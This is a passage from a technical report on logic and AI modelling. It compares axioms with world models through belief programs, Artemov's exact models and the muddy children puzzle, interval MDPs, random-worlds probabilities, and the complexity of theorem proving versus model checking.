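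The robot's goal is to be between 2 and 6 units from the wall. It is programmed to use the sonar until it is confident about its distance h, move forward by the expected value of h minus 4, and repeat these steps until its degree of belief that it is in the right range exceeds 0.8.

This degree of belief starts at 4/10 = 0.4. In the session that Belle and Levesque print, the first sonar reading is 4.1. The weight of each distance h is now proportional to exp(−(4.1 − h)²/32), so the robot's degree of belief is the integral of this function from 2 to 6 divided by its integral from 2 to 12, or about 0.57. A second reading of 3.4 multiplies the weights by exp(−(3.4 − h)²/32) and raises the degree of belief to about 0.71. The expected distance is then 5.0, so the robot should try to move 1.0 forward, which is the command in the printed session.

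After two more readings and a final move of 0.0, the session ends with a degree of belief of about 0.809, but the printed axioms give about 0.7. The printed program also shouldn't have moved the robot after two readings, because it requires a degree of belief above 0.8 that h is within 0.4 units of its expected value, and the axioms give only about 0.14 at that point. The session probably used different settings.

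The integrals become impractical after many actions, because every noisy movement adds another variable. ALLEGRO instead estimates expected values from a large sample of possible distances, 100,000 in the experiments. After each movement, it shifts every distance by a separate random amount, and after each sonar reading, it adjusts the distances' weights. Belle and Levesque proved that for any run that ends, the axioms entail a particular expected value exactly when the sample's average approaches that value as the sample grows.

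### Verifying belief programs

*On the Verification of Belief Programs* (Liu and Lakemeyer, 2022) studies how to check such programs before they are run. In its example, a robot on a line is looking for coffee at position 2. The axioms state only that the robot's true position is 0 or less, while the robot considers positions 0 and 1 equally likely. The robot also believes its coffee sensor is perfect, but at position 2 the sensor detects the coffee only 80% of the time, and at positions 1 and 3 it gives a false alarm 10% of the time.

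Liu and Lakemeyer ask whether the robot has at least a 0.05 probability of becoming certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee. The robot has infinitely many possible starting positions, and each gives a different POMDP. Liu and Lakemeyer group the positions into three types (0, −1 and everything below −1) and check one finite model for each type.

From position 0, the robot tries to move one unit east and succeeds with probability 0.5. At position 1, the sensor gives a false alarm with probability 0.1, and the robot, which trusts its sensor, becomes mistakenly certain that it is at position 2. This happens with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. From the other starting positions, the probability is 0. The property has to hold from every starting position, so the program fails the check.

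This method always gives an answer when the property concerns a fixed number of steps and the action outcomes, sensor readings and initial beliefs are finite in number. Without a limit on the steps, Liu and Lakemeyer proved that no algorithm can verify every belief program, even under either of two restrictions:

- each action's effects are the same in every state, though its likelihoods may vary;
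- the likelihoods are the same in every state, though an action's effects may depend on the objects it involves.

When neither effects nor likelihoods depend on the state, which rules out sensing, the question was still open in 2022.

Verification is easier if the robot can see the state. Liu and Lakemeyer report that in 2013 Jens Claßen and colleagues found an algorithm that verifies Golog programs if their axioms use at most two variables, their actions affect only the objects they name, and the programs don't leave the choice of those objects open. Later work relaxed the condition on the actions and extended the result to DTGolog under similar restrictions.

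### Theory, world model or both?

By the definitions at the start of this report, ALLEGRO's description of the wall is a set of axioms, because it consists of sentences that somebody puts forward as approximately true. It also defines a world model, because it fixes the initial weights and all the likelihoods, so every question about the robot's degrees of belief after a given sequence of actions and readings has one answer. DTGolog's axioms also define a world model when they describe the initial state completely.

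McAllester could reply that the axioms here are just a notation for the world model and add nothing to it. This reply is most convincing for Poole's system, which is designed to express all uncertainty as probabilities. But Poole notes that any consequence of the program that doesn't depend on nature's choices is true in every possible world. We can therefore prove some things before choosing any probabilities, whereas a simulation with a missing probability won't run.

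The reply fails for the coffee robot. Its axioms leave the starting position open, and each possible position gives a different world model. Without the axioms, we would have to choose one position or invent probabilities for all of them. We still need the models to calculate the 0.05.

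## Can one model express incomplete knowledge?

The axioms for the coffee robot left its starting position open, so Liu and Lakemeyer needed a separate model for each type of position. In *Towards Syntactic Epistemic Logic* (2022), the logician Sergei Artemov argues that, for descriptions of what agents know, it is usually impossible to build a single model that represents both what we know and what we don't. He objects that epistemic logicians and game theorists often read a description in words, draw the "natural" structure for it, and then treat that structure as the definition of the situation.

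### Alice, Bob and the coin

Artemov begins with a very short description: "A tossed coin lands heads up. Alice sees the coin, Bob does not." If h is "the coin shows heads", this amounts to h ∧ K_A h ∧ ¬K_B h. Students usually draw two worlds, heads and tails, with a link between them for Bob. The description is true at the heads world, but so are two other sentences:

- K_A ¬K_B h: Alice knows that Bob doesn't know that the coin shows heads.
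- K_B (K_A h ∨ K_A ¬h): Bob knows that Alice knows which side is up.

Neither sentence follows from the description. If Alice suspects that Bob peeked, we add another heads world, in which Bob does know how the coin landed, and link it to the actual world for Alice. The description is still true at the actual world, but K_A ¬K_B h is now false there. If Bob suspects that Alice had her eyes shut, we can link the actual world to a tails world for Bob where she doesn't know how the coin landed, which makes the other sentence false.

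The same two-world drawing was right in the door example, where A could see the door and Q couldn't, because we assumed common knowledge of who could see it. The coin description doesn't include that assumption.

### Exact models

Artemov calls a structure, together with one of its worlds, an exact model of a theory if the sentences true at that world are exactly the ones the theory proves. The two-world drawing is not an exact model of the coin description, because it makes some sentences true that the description does not prove. Artemov proves that a consistent theory about agents' knowledge has an exact model if and only if it is deductively complete.

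A theory with an exact model is deductively complete. For every sentence, either it or its negation is true at the model's chosen world, and the theory proves whichever is true.

For the other direction, suppose that a theory is consistent and deductively complete, and let T be the set of all sentences it proves. For every sentence, T contains either the sentence or its negation, but never both, so T is called a maximal consistent set. To find a world where exactly the sentences in T are true, Artemov uses the canonical model, a single Kripke structure that has every maximal consistent set as a world. Agent i has a link from α to β if β contains φ whenever α contains Kᵢφ. By a standard result, the Truth Lemma, a sentence is true at a world of this structure exactly if it belongs to that world. Since T is one of the worlds, the canonical model with T as the chosen world is an exact model of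 the theory.

This structure has only four worlds with one agent and one basic sentence, but with two agents it has uncountably many, so nobody could draw it. Some complete theories also have small exact models, but the theorem doesn't supply them.

It takes a lot to make a theory complete. Suppose there are two agents and one basic sentence, m. The axiom m alone doesn't settle whether agent 1 knows m. If we add that both agents know m, the theory still doesn't settle whether agent 2 knows that agent 1 knows m. But if we add that m is common knowledge, the theory is complete.

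The direction of the theorem that limits modellers is the easy one, so the argument depends mostly on two further claims, that most descriptions are incomplete and that a model ought to be exact. Artemov supports the first with examples and intuition, not a count. A modeller can also dispute the second, because a world model is supposed to resemble the situation rather than someone's description of it, and in the actual situation Alice either knows that Bob is ignorant or doesn't. A modeller who can ask her can build the right model, but one who has only the description must guess, and the finished model doesn't show which parts were guessed.

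### Two muddy children

In the muddy children puzzle the natural structure is exact, but it takes a proof to show this. With two children, let m₁ and m₂ be the sentences that child 1 and child 2 are muddy. There are two axioms, both of them common knowledge:

- Each child knows whether the other is muddy.
- Neither child knows whether he himself is muddy.

The usual structure is the two-child version of the cube, a square with the worlds 11, 10, 01 and 00.

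To justify the square, Artemov proves that the axioms, together with a statement of who is muddy, settle every sentence in the same way as the corresponding world. The proof works up from short sentences to longer ones. The statement of who is muddy settles m₁ and m₂ directly, and the cases for "not" and "and" are easy. The remaining case is K₁X, where we have already proved the result for X. For example, child 1 has a link from world 11 to world 01.

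1. Suppose X is true at both worlds. The axioms then prove X from m₁ ∧ m₂ and also from ¬m₁ ∧ m₂, so they prove m₂ → X. Because the axioms are common knowledge, child 1 knows this too. He can see that child 2 is muddy, so he knows X.
2. Suppose X is false at 01. The axioms then prove m₂ → (X → m₁), and child 1 again knows this. If he knew X, he would know that he was muddy, which contradicts the axiom about ignorance. So he doesn't know X.
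3. Suppose X is false at 11. Nobody can know something false, so child 1 doesn't know X.

The same reasoning works at the other worlds, for child 2, and for any number of children.

Steps 1 and 2 would fail if the axioms were merely true, because child 1 might then not know them. Artemov remarks that without a proof like this, the usual solution is for a different puzzle, about robots programmed to reason with the square. Fagin and colleagues point out that the children's reasoning requires less than common knowledge. With two muddy children, each need only know that the other can see, heard the father and is truthful. A description that assumed only this would still imply the children's answers, but it would be incomplete and so have no exact model.

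### When the father announces the number

In Artemov's variant of the puzzle, the father announces exactly how many children are muddy, and it becomes common knowledge that every child knows whether he is one of them. The description doesn't mention whether any child knew this beforehand. Suppose there are two children, both muddy, and it is common knowledge that they can see each other. Several starting structures fit, including these:

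- the square, where neither child knows about his own forehead;
- the single world 11, where both already know, perhaps because there is a mirror;
- the worlds 11 and 01 with a link for child 1, where only child 2 knows.

They disagree about K₁m₁, so the theory is incomplete, and by the theorem no single structure is an exact model of it.

The puzzle is still easy to solve. If the father announces that k children are muddy, a child who sees k muddy foreheads knows that his own is clean, and a child who sees k − 1 knows that his own is muddy. Every child sees one of these two numbers, so every child can work out whether he is muddy. They can all follow this argument, they all know that they can, and so on, so the result is common knowledge.

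A modeller who had started with the square would have reached the same answer, because the announcement "two of you are muddy" leaves only the world 11 in any of the three structures. Artemov explains such successes by saying that people try not to use features of a structure that the description doesn't support, just as geometers avoid relying on accidental features of a diagram. A model checker can't do this, because it has only the structure. If we use it to check whether child 1 learnt anything about his own forehead from the announcement, the answer is yes for the square and no for the single world, although the description supports neither answer.

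The same thing happens in a game that Artemov adapts from game theory. Alice moves first, then Bob, then Alice again, and at each turn the player can stop the game or continue:

| How the game ends | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stops at her first turn | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops | 1 | 4 |
| Alice stops at her second turn | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 6 |

Both players are rational and avoid risk, but we don't assume that either knows this about the other. At her second turn Alice would stop, since 4 is more than 3. Since she would stop, Bob can't know that she wouldn't. He therefore can't rule out getting only 3 if he continues, so he stops and takes 4. For the same reason, Alice can't rule out that Bob will stop, which would leave her with 1, so she stops at once and takes 2. This argument doesn't depend on whether Bob knows what Alice would do at her second turn, but in a single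 structure he either knows it or doesn't.

### Keeping several structures

A modeller could keep every structure that satisfies the description and accept only the sentences that are true in all of them. This is correct, because the theory entails every such sentence, and Artemov recommends the same approach. But infinitely many structures satisfy the coin description, so the modeller needs a finite way to specify them, and the obvious one is to write down the axioms.

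A model can also leave some truth values blank. Bruns and Godefroid's *Generalized Model Checking* studies partial Kripke structures, in which a basic sentence can be true, false or unknown at a world. One partial structure represents all the complete structures that fill in its blanks. To evaluate longer sentences, we rank false below unknown and unknown below true. "S and T" takes the lower of the two values, "S or T" takes the higher, and the negation of an unknown sentence is unknown.

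These rules fail on the three blocks that illustrated Moore's argument. Block A is green, block C isn't, and the colour of block B, between them, is unknown. The sentences "A is green and B isn't" and "B is green and C isn't" are therefore both unknown. By the rule for "or", it is also unknown whether at least one of them is true, although one must be, whatever colour B is. Bruns and Godefroid noticed the same problem with "p or not p", so they defined a more thorough reading, on which a sentence is unknown only if some ways of completing the structure make it true and others make it false.

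The thorough reading gives the right answer for the blocks. But if everything in the partial structure is unknown, applying it means working out whether the sentence is true in all structures, some or none, which is a theorem prover's task. The simpler rules need at most two ordinary model checks, and any definite answer they give is correct, but they miss some answers that follow from the description.

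### Adding possible worlds

We usually represent ignorance in a Kripke structure by adding worlds, but this represents the agents' ignorance, not the modeller's. When we added another heads world for Alice, we went from a structure where she knows that Bob is ignorant to one where she doesn't. Neither structure leaves open whether she knows it. We could add an extra agent to represent the modeller, with links between all the candidate structures, but this only collects the candidates in one diagram.

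Extra worlds can misrepresent even an agent's own ignorance. In *Knowing the Model*, Artemov (2016) describes Ann, who watches Bob toss a coin. She knows that it will show heads or tails, but it has never occurred to her that the stakes might be too high for her to play without insurance. Suppose that they are, and call this condition Q. If the structure contains only a heads world and a tails world, with Q true at both, then Ann knows Q. To prevent this, we must add a heads world and a tails world where Q is false. But then Ann is considering whether Q holds, and she ought to buy insurance right away. The added worlds are fictional, because the real Ann has never thought about Q.

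Adding worlds to a Kripke structure cannot represent someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic but not some theorem that follows from them, because agents in such a structure know every consequence of what they know.

In Artemov's more general models, a sentence can be true at every world an agent considers possible without the agent knowing it. The worlds in these models are maximal consistent sets of sentences, including sentences about what each agent knows. Fagin and colleagues discuss other extensions, such as recording which sentences an agent is aware of. These methods all put sentences back into the model. Ordinary worlds are enough for card players, who have thought of every deal and know only their own cards.

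### One probability distribution or many

A modeller could also assign each candidate a probability. Suppose we know only that a push on the closed door works with some fixed probability p between 0.5 and 0.9. If we treat all values in this range as equally likely, the first push works with probability 0.7. But we could just as well describe the door by the average number of pushes it needs, 1/p, which lies between about 1.11 and 2. If we treat all values of 1/p as equally likely, the first push works with probability about 0.66. The evidence doesn't favour either distribution. Each also has consequences that nobody has observed. For example, if all values of p are equally likely, there is an even chance that p is above 0.7.

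To avoid adding such claims, we can keep all the distributions that fit the evidence and report the lowest and highest answers. The probability that the first push works is then between 0.5 and 0.9. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (Bacchus, Grove and colleagues, 1996) traces a related practice to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who based the probability of a single case on the narrowest class with suitable statistics. If between 70% and 90% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis, and we know only that a patient called Eric has jaundice, our degree of belief that he has hepatitis should lie between 0.7 and 0.9.

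An interval MDP applies this idea to a whole decision process by giving a range for each transition probability. For the door, with p between 0.5 and 0.9 and the probability of swinging shut still 0.5, the plain controller's long-run average reward is p/(p + 0.5), which lies between 0.5 and 0.643. These bounds hold even if p changes from one push to the next, as long as it stays in the range. The interval MDP is a single finite object that represents infinitely many MDPs, and algorithms can find the bounds without listing those MDPs.

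However, an interval MDP treats each range separately. If we know that two doors from the same factory have the same unknown probability p of opening, the ranges alone still allow 0.5 for one door and 0.9 for the other. To rule this out, we have to add the equation p₁ = p₂, which is an axiom about the probabilities.

### Counting structures

A range doesn't always determine what to do, whereas a single distribution lets us compare the expected results of any two actions. Grove, Halpern and Koller, in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, show how to get such a distribution from axioms alone. In their random-worlds method, we consider all structures with N individuals and treat them as equally likely. The degree of belief in a sentence φ, given a set of axioms KB, is:

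(number of structures that satisfy both φ and KB) / (number of structures that satisfy KB)

Since we usually don't know N but expect it to be large, they take the limit of this fraction as N grows.

Their example concerns hospital patients. Everyone with hepatitis has jaundice, 80% of those with jaundice have hepatitis, and Eric has jaundice. To find our degree of belief that Eric has hepatitis, we can count the structures that satisfy these axioms when there are five patients. For the figure to be exactly 80%, the number with jaundice must be a multiple of five, so all five have jaundice and exactly one doesn't have hepatitis. There are five ways to choose that patient and five ways to choose which patient is Eric, which gives 25 structures. Eric has hepatitis in 20 of them, so our degree of belief is 20/25 = 0.8.

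Grove and colleagues replace "equal" with "approximately equal", because the figure of 80% should not force all five patients to have jaundice. The degree of belief then approaches 0.8 as the number of patients grows. Learning that Eric is a child does not change this degree of belief, because nothing in the axioms connects childhood with hepatitis.

The method also treats properties as independent unless the axioms connect them. If about 25% of patients have blue eyes, the degree of belief that Eric has both blue eyes and hepatitis is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Grove and colleagues think it would be strange to assume a correlation without a reason. But not knowing of a correlation isn't evidence of independence. If we know only that the two probabilities are 0.25 and 0.8, the probability of both can be anything from 0.05 to 0.25.

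Applying the same idea to the door gives stranger results. We count its logs under axioms A1 to A3, write c for closed and o for open, and suppose that the door is closed at step 0. Over steps 0 to 3, the axioms exclude only cccc, which leaves seven patterns:

cooo, cooc, coco, cocc, ccoo, ccoc, ccco

A1 to A3 also leave some pushes and passages undecided, but this multiplies the count for every pattern by the same number. The door is open at step 1 in four of the seven patterns, so our degree of belief that the first push works is 4/7, or about 0.57. If we had counted only steps 0 and 1, there would be two patterns, co and cc, and our degree of belief would be 1/2. Our belief about the first push therefore depends on how many later steps we include, although we have learnt nothing about the door.

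Bacchus and colleagues assume that the axioms contain everything the agent knows, including any statistics. If we add an axiom that about 80% of pushes on a closed door open it, a count over long logs gives an answer close to 0.8. So the method works well when the axioms include relevant statistics, but otherwise the answer depends mostly on the choice of language and what we decided to count.

Relations between individuals also make degrees of belief harder to find. If the axioms use only names and one-place predicates such as "has jaundice", then for large N the proportion of each kind of individual is similar in most structures. These proportions have the greatest entropy, meaning that they are as even as the axioms permit, so we can often find the degree of belief by maximising entropy instead of counting. Grove and colleagues suspect that this method fails completely once there are two-place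 predicates such as "infected by". With such predicates, the fraction may not approach a limit even if the axioms contain no statistics, and no algorithm can decide in general whether it does. Descriptions of several agents usually need two-place predicates, for instance to state who can see whom.

### Testing whether one model is enough

For a particular task, we can look for two models that fit all the evidence but disagree on a question we need to answer. If there are none, any model that fits the evidence will do. This is why the modeller could safely start with the square to find out what the children know after the father announces the number. If there are two, we should check whether their disagreement affects what we would do.

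Suppose again that p is fixed but we know only that it lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and we must choose between the plain door controller and the one that waits after two failures. The plain controller's average is between 0.5 and 0.643, and the waiting controller's is between 0.462 and 0.641. These ranges overlap, but the plain controller is better for every value of p, because waiting uses up a step without making the door easier to open. So one model with p guessed to be 0.8 leads to the right choice.

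Suppose the robot could take another route, which we know earns 0.57 per step. The door is better only if p is above about 0.66, so the best route differs among the models that fit the evidence. Putting a distribution over these models doesn't help much, because the choice depends on which distribution we use. If we treat all values of p as equally likely, the door's expected average is 0.579 and we choose the door. If we treat all values of 1/p as equally likely, it is 0.565 and we choose the other route. A designer guarding against the worst case would also choose the other route, since the door may earn only 0.5. But it would be better to test the door first to find out whether more than about 66% of pushes work.

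## The cost of proving and the cost of checking

Deciding whether a theory entails a sentence is usually much harder than evaluating the sentence in one finite structure. The table compares the worst cases, assuming the structure is given as a complete list of its worlds (or states) and links. "Size" is the size of this list, and "length" is the length of the sentence.

| Logic | Does a finite theory entail the sentence? | Is the sentence true in a listed structure? |
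|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | co-NP-complete | Linear time |
| First-order logic | Undecidable | PSPACE-complete, but polynomial time for any fixed sentence |
| Knowledge, two or more agents | PSPACE-complete | Time proportional to size × length |
| The same with common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete | Polynomial time |
| CTL (branching futures) | EXPTIME-complete | Time proportional to size × length |
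| LTL (single histories) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete; time proportional to size × an exponential in the length |

PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXPTIME contains those solvable in exponential time. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has evidence that we can check in polynomial time, such as a list of truth values that makes the axioms true and the sentence false. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any other problem in it. EXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. Most researchers believe the same of co-NP-complete and PSPACE-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

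The gap between proving and checking is widest in first-order logic. Vardi recounts in *From Löwenheim to PSL and SVA* that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no algorithm decides which first-order sentences are valid, meaning true in every structure. If a theory entails a sentence, a search through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof of it, but otherwise the search may never end. Evaluating a sentence in a finite structure always ends, because with k nested quantifiers and N things in the domain, there are at most N^k combinations to try. Three quantifiers over 1,000 things give up to a billion combinations.

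This undecidability does not affect the door axioms. A1 to A3 apply only one-place predicates to time steps, and in 1962 Richard Büchi found an algorithm that decides entailment for such sentences when the time steps are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The algorithm can be very slow, since no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its running time. But A1 is about as short in LTL, where entailment is only PSPACE-complete. An axiomatiser can therefore greatly reduce the worst-case running time by choosing a language no richer than the problem requires.

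*Completeness and Complexity* shows that we can decide whether a sentence about knowledge is provable without constructing a proof. If a sentence of length n about several agents' knowledge is true in some structure, it is true in one with at most 2^n worlds. We can therefore list all the structures up to that size and check whether the sentence's negation is true in any of them. If it is true in none, the sentence is provable. Faster methods exist, but Fagin and colleagues conclude that no prover for these logics is likely to run quickly on every input.

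### CTL: checking is far cheaper

A CTL operator combines A ("on every path from here") or E ("on some path from here") with a word about time, such as F ("eventually") or G ("always"). Take the plain door controller and the version of the door where a push cannot fail three times in a row. There are four states: open, and closed with no, one or two failures. To find out where AF open ("on every path, the door is eventually open") is true, we label states as follows:

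1. Label the open state.
2. Closed with two failures leads only to the open state, so label it.
3. Closed with one failure leads to the open state or to closed with two failures. Both have the label, so label this state too.
4. Closed with no failures leads to the open state or to closed with one failure, so label it as well.

The sentence is true at all four states. For each state, a program can store the number of successors that still lack the label, and subtract one whenever a successor gets it. The program then follows each link only once for each operator in the sentence, which gives the time in the table. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, recall that the original algorithm took time proportional to the square of the structure's size.

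Entailment in CTL is hard because a short set of axioms can describe a large game. Suppose we and an opponent take turns flipping one of n switches. We can write axioms that require a branch for every move the opponent could make, but only one for our reply, and that forbid any position where we have lost. A structure that satisfies these axioms exists exactly when we have a winning strategy. The axioms grow only polynomially with n, but the game has at least 2^n positions, and for some games of this kind every algorithm takes exponential time to determine who wins. If we already have a structure, we only have to check whether it satisfies the axioms.

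### LTL: the worst cases match

An LTL sentence describes a single history, and it is true in a structure if it is true on every path from the starting states. Demri and Schnoebelen (2002), in *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases*, describe it as well known that checking and satisfiability are both PSPACE-complete for this logic. (A sentence is valid exactly if its negation is not satisfiable, so entailment is PSPACE-complete too.)

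Proving and checking are equally hard because we can turn each problem into the other. For a language with three basic sentences, p₁, p₂ and p₃, we build a ring of six states, one for each sentence being true and one for each being false. Both p₁ states lead to both p₂ states, both p₂ states lead to both p₃ states, and both p₃ states lead back to both p₁ states. One trip round the ring gives each basic sentence a truth value, so an endless path gives an endless history, and every possible history has its own path. To decide whether an LTL sentence is valid, we rewrite it so that one time step becomes one trip, then check it on the ring. To turn checking into proving, we describe the listed structure by a sentence α specifying which states can follow which. Then φ is true in the structure exactly if α → φ is valid.

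The ring doesn't work for CTL, because a CTL sentence is valid only if it is true for every way the future could branch. The ring contains every history, but it branches in only one way.

LTL checking is still practical because the time it takes grows exponentially only with the length of the sentence, which is usually short. To check that whenever the door is closed, it opens later, written G(¬open → F open), we build an automaton that recognises the histories where this fails. It needs only two states, a waiting state and a second state that it may enter when the door is closed and can stay in only while the door remains closed. We then run the automaton alongside the structure and look for a loop where it stays in the second state, which would mean that the door never opens again.

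For the controller that waits after two failures, the structure has four states, so there are at most eight combinations. If we use the door where any push can fail, the search finds a loop of two failed pushes, a wait and a return to the start. The robot stays in this loop forever with probability 0, but only the possibility of each step matters in LTL. A longer sentence could require a much larger automaton. Clarke and colleagues accept this exponential factor because, for a given sentence, doubling the size of the structure only doubles the time.

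### Structures too large to list

The favourable figures in the right-hand column are all relative to the size of the structure, which may be enormous. Artemov points out that the structure for n muddy children has 2^n worlds, whereas the number of axioms grows only as n². With 30 children, the structure has more than a billion worlds, but there are only 900 axioms, made up of 870 statements that one child knows whether another is muddy and 30 that a child doesn't know whether he himself is. For a game of poker with four players, Artemov counts over 10^24 ways to deal the cards. A computer checking a billion deals a second would need tens of millions of years to check them all.

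If one robot and its door have four combined states, each additional robot with a door multiplies the number of states by four. Twenty robots with a door each therefore have 4^20 combined states, or more than 10^12. Engineers call this growth the state explosion problem.

In 1987 Kenneth McMillan realised that a model checker could describe sets of states instead of listing each state. In 1990 J. R. Burch, McMillan and colleagues used this method, called symbolic model checking, to handle more than 10^20 states. Like MCMAS, their program stored each set as a binary decision diagram, which branches on one yes-or-no variable at a time and ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". It also stored the possible transitions as a diagram.

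In the muddy children puzzle with 100 children, there are about 10^30 worlds. After the father's announcement and 49 rounds of "No", the remaining worlds are those with at least 50 muddy children. A diagram can represent this set with 2,550 nodes, because it goes through the foreheads in order and records only how many have been muddy so far. Artemov is therefore comparing short axioms with a listed structure, and the list isn't needed in this case.

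According to Clarke and colleagues, refinements of the method later handled more than 10^120 states. But the number of states is a poor measure of difficulty, since a circuit of 400 unconnected switches has more than 10^120 states and is trivial to check. No method avoids state explosion in general. For example, every binary decision diagram for the middle output bit of a circuit that multiplies two n-bit numbers is exponentially large in n, whatever order it reads the variables in.

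Another way to save space is to merge states. If a sentence about all paths, such as "the robot never walks into a closed door", is true in the merged structure, it is also true in the original, but a sentence that is true in the original can be false in the merged structure. Suppose we merge the three closed states of the door that has to open on the third push. The merged state has a link to itself, so AF open, which was true before the merge, is false there. The model checker reports a path on which the door stays closed forever. When we try to follow this path in the original structure, the third push opens the door, so the counterexample is spurious and we have to split the merged state. Software can repeat this checking and splitting until it finds a proof or a real counterexample.

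Bounded model checking, which Clarke and colleagues thought was probably the most widely used technique for hardware in 2009, turns checking back into a question of propositional logic. To test whether the door must eventually open, we write a formula with variables for the states at steps 0 to k. The formula requires that the first state is a starting state, each state can follow the one before, the last state leads back to itself or an earlier state, and the door is closed throughout. A program called a SAT solver searches for truth values that make the formula true. For the waiting robot with unlimited failures, it finds none when k = 1, but when k = 2 it finds the loop we saw earlier.

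If the solver finds no solution, it has proved that there is no counterexample of that length. This is theorem proving, though in a very simple logic. Propositional satisfiability is NP-complete, so the worst case is bad, but solvers often do far better. Clarke and colleagues report a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory elements, which could have over 10^2,800 states. The formula had four million variables, and the solver found the shortest counterexample, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. To prove that there is no counterexample of any length, we also need to know how large the bound k has to be, and this is hard to compute.

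### When the input is a program

A structure with 10^20 states is too large to write out by hand, so the input to a model checker is normally a short program, like the three PRISM commands for the waiting robot. If we change that program so that the robot waits after a million failures instead of two, the text grows by a few characters and the structure grows from four states to 1,000,002. Such a program is a compact description of a structure, much as a theory is, but unlike a theory it can't leave any part of the structure unspecified.

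The fair comparison is therefore between how hard it is to prove something from short axioms and how hard it is to check a short program. In *The complexity of model checking concurrent programs against CTLK specifications*, Lomuscio and Raimondi study structures made up of several small programs running side by side. CTL checking takes polynomial time when the input is a listed structure, but is PSPACE-complete when the input is the set of programs. It stays PSPACE-complete if we add sentences about what each agent knows. The result applies to the input languages of real tools, including MCMAS.

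Their algorithm needs little memory because it never stores the whole structure. To test whether agent i fails to know φ, it guesses another reachable state in which agent i's own program is in the same condition and φ is false. It stores only the states it is currently considering and a counter that keeps it from looping forever. With 2^100 states, the counter needs only about 100 bits. The algorithm can still take exponential time, because it may have to try an enormous number of guesses.

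For CTL, checking is then PSPACE-complete and proving is EXPTIME-complete. Nobody has proved that these classes differ, so checking no longer has the large and certain advantage shown in the table. For LTL, the two problems still have the same complexity. Checking a program is often much faster than the worst case because the program's structure is regular, but the same can be true of proving from axioms. As Vardi explains, Church observed in 1963 that we can translate a circuit into a sentence and then ask whether that sentence implies the property we want.

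### Scoring a controller and finding the best one

The gap between evaluating something and searching for it also appears in probabilistic world models. To score a fixed controller in a finite model, we solve linear equations, like the balance equations for the door. Rintanen's *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* shows that this takes polynomial time if we list the states, and at most exponential time if a short description generates them. With 40 yes-or-no variables for the world and 10 bits of memory for the controller, there may be 2^50 combined states, or about 10^15, and each needs an equation.

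If the agent always sees the state, finding the best controller is not much harder. For a listed MDP, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. For an MDP given by a short description, deciding whether any controller reaches a given average reward is EXPTIME-complete. Rintanen shows this with a game like the one with the switches, in which the controller plays against random moves and earns 1 per step until it loses.

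In a POMDP, the best action may depend on everything the agent has observed. A robot whose camera reports "open" or "closed" at each step could have seen over a billion different sequences of reports after 30 steps. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) compares planning in MDPs and POMDPs over a number of steps fixed in advance. With at most K states, K actions and K steps, planning for an MDP takes time proportional to K⁴, because it requires a sum over the possible next states for each step, state and action. Exact planning for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard.

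Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon published a proof in 1999 that uses an agent that sees nothing, so its plan is a string of actions. Deciding whether some string succeeds with a probability above a given threshold is equivalent to a question about probabilistic automata that was already known to be undecidable. Longer strings may keep doing better than shorter ones, and there is no general rule for when to stop looking.

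We could still list all finite controllers, from the smallest up, and score each one. If one beats the target, we will eventually find it, but if none does, the search never ends. Searching for a first-order proof has the same limitation. Axioms offer no advantage here, however, because translating the POMDP into sentences leaves the same question to answer.

Some restrictions remove the difficulty. In a revealing POMDP, there is always some chance that the agent learns which state it is in. The robot with the poor camera would meet this condition if, say, one report in a hundred came with a reliable signal that it was correct. *Revelations* (2024) presents classes of revealing POMDPs for which many goals become decidable. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) lists reaching a given state with at least a given probability as one of these goals.

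### What better provers change

When model checking began in the early 1980s, people verified programs mainly by writing proofs by hand. Clarke and colleagues recall that this was tedious, required ingenuity and did not scale to large programs. AI systems based on language models now find proofs of research-level theorems, and a proof checker can verify some of these proofs line by line. The system may make many mistakes during its search, but the checker rejects any proof that contains one. This greatly weakens the old objection that proofs take too much human effort.

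Church and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide whether any given first-order sentence is valid, so no computable function of a valid sentence's length can limit the length of its shortest proof. If one did, we could decide validity by trying every string up to that limit. Even the shortest proofs of some fairly short sentences are therefore too long for any machine to write down.

A better prover also doesn't show us what is wrong when there is no proof. If we try to prove that the waiting robot always gets through the door when any push can fail, the search keeps running or stops without an answer. A model checker returns the loop of two failed pushes and a wait, which shows the designer what to fix. Clarke and colleagues report that some people use model checkers only for these counterexamples. A prover can also find them if it searches for a counterexample and a proof at the same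 time, but that search is part of a modeller's work.

Better provers help most with questions about infinitely many structures. Checking the muddy children puzzle with 30 children doesn't settle it for 31, but a proof by induction covers every number. Suppose that whenever exactly k children are muddy, the muddy ones all say "Yes" to the k-th question. If k + 1 are muddy, each of them sees k muddy foreheads and expects a "Yes" at the k-th question if his own is clean. Nobody says "Yes", so at the next question he knows that he is muddy. Clarke and colleagues note that for some families of systems, checking a single system of fixed size settles the question for every size, but someone first has to prove that this one system is enough.

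## What happens when the description is slightly wrong

No description of a real door is exactly right. McAllester asked only that axioms be approximately true, but a proof in classical logic guarantees its conclusion only for structures that satisfy the axioms exactly. If the real door violates an axiom even once, a proof from that axiom no longer guarantees anything about the door.

### One false axiom

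Suppose the Markov chain describes the door exactly, so that each push fails with probability 0.2. Whenever the door shuts, the next three pushes all fail with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. Under 1% of the periods when the door is closed therefore violate Axiom A1, which requires one of any three successive pushes to work. But an endless run almost certainly contains infinitely many such periods, so A1 is false of almost every endless run. Starting from a closed door, the first violation comes after about 400 steps on average.

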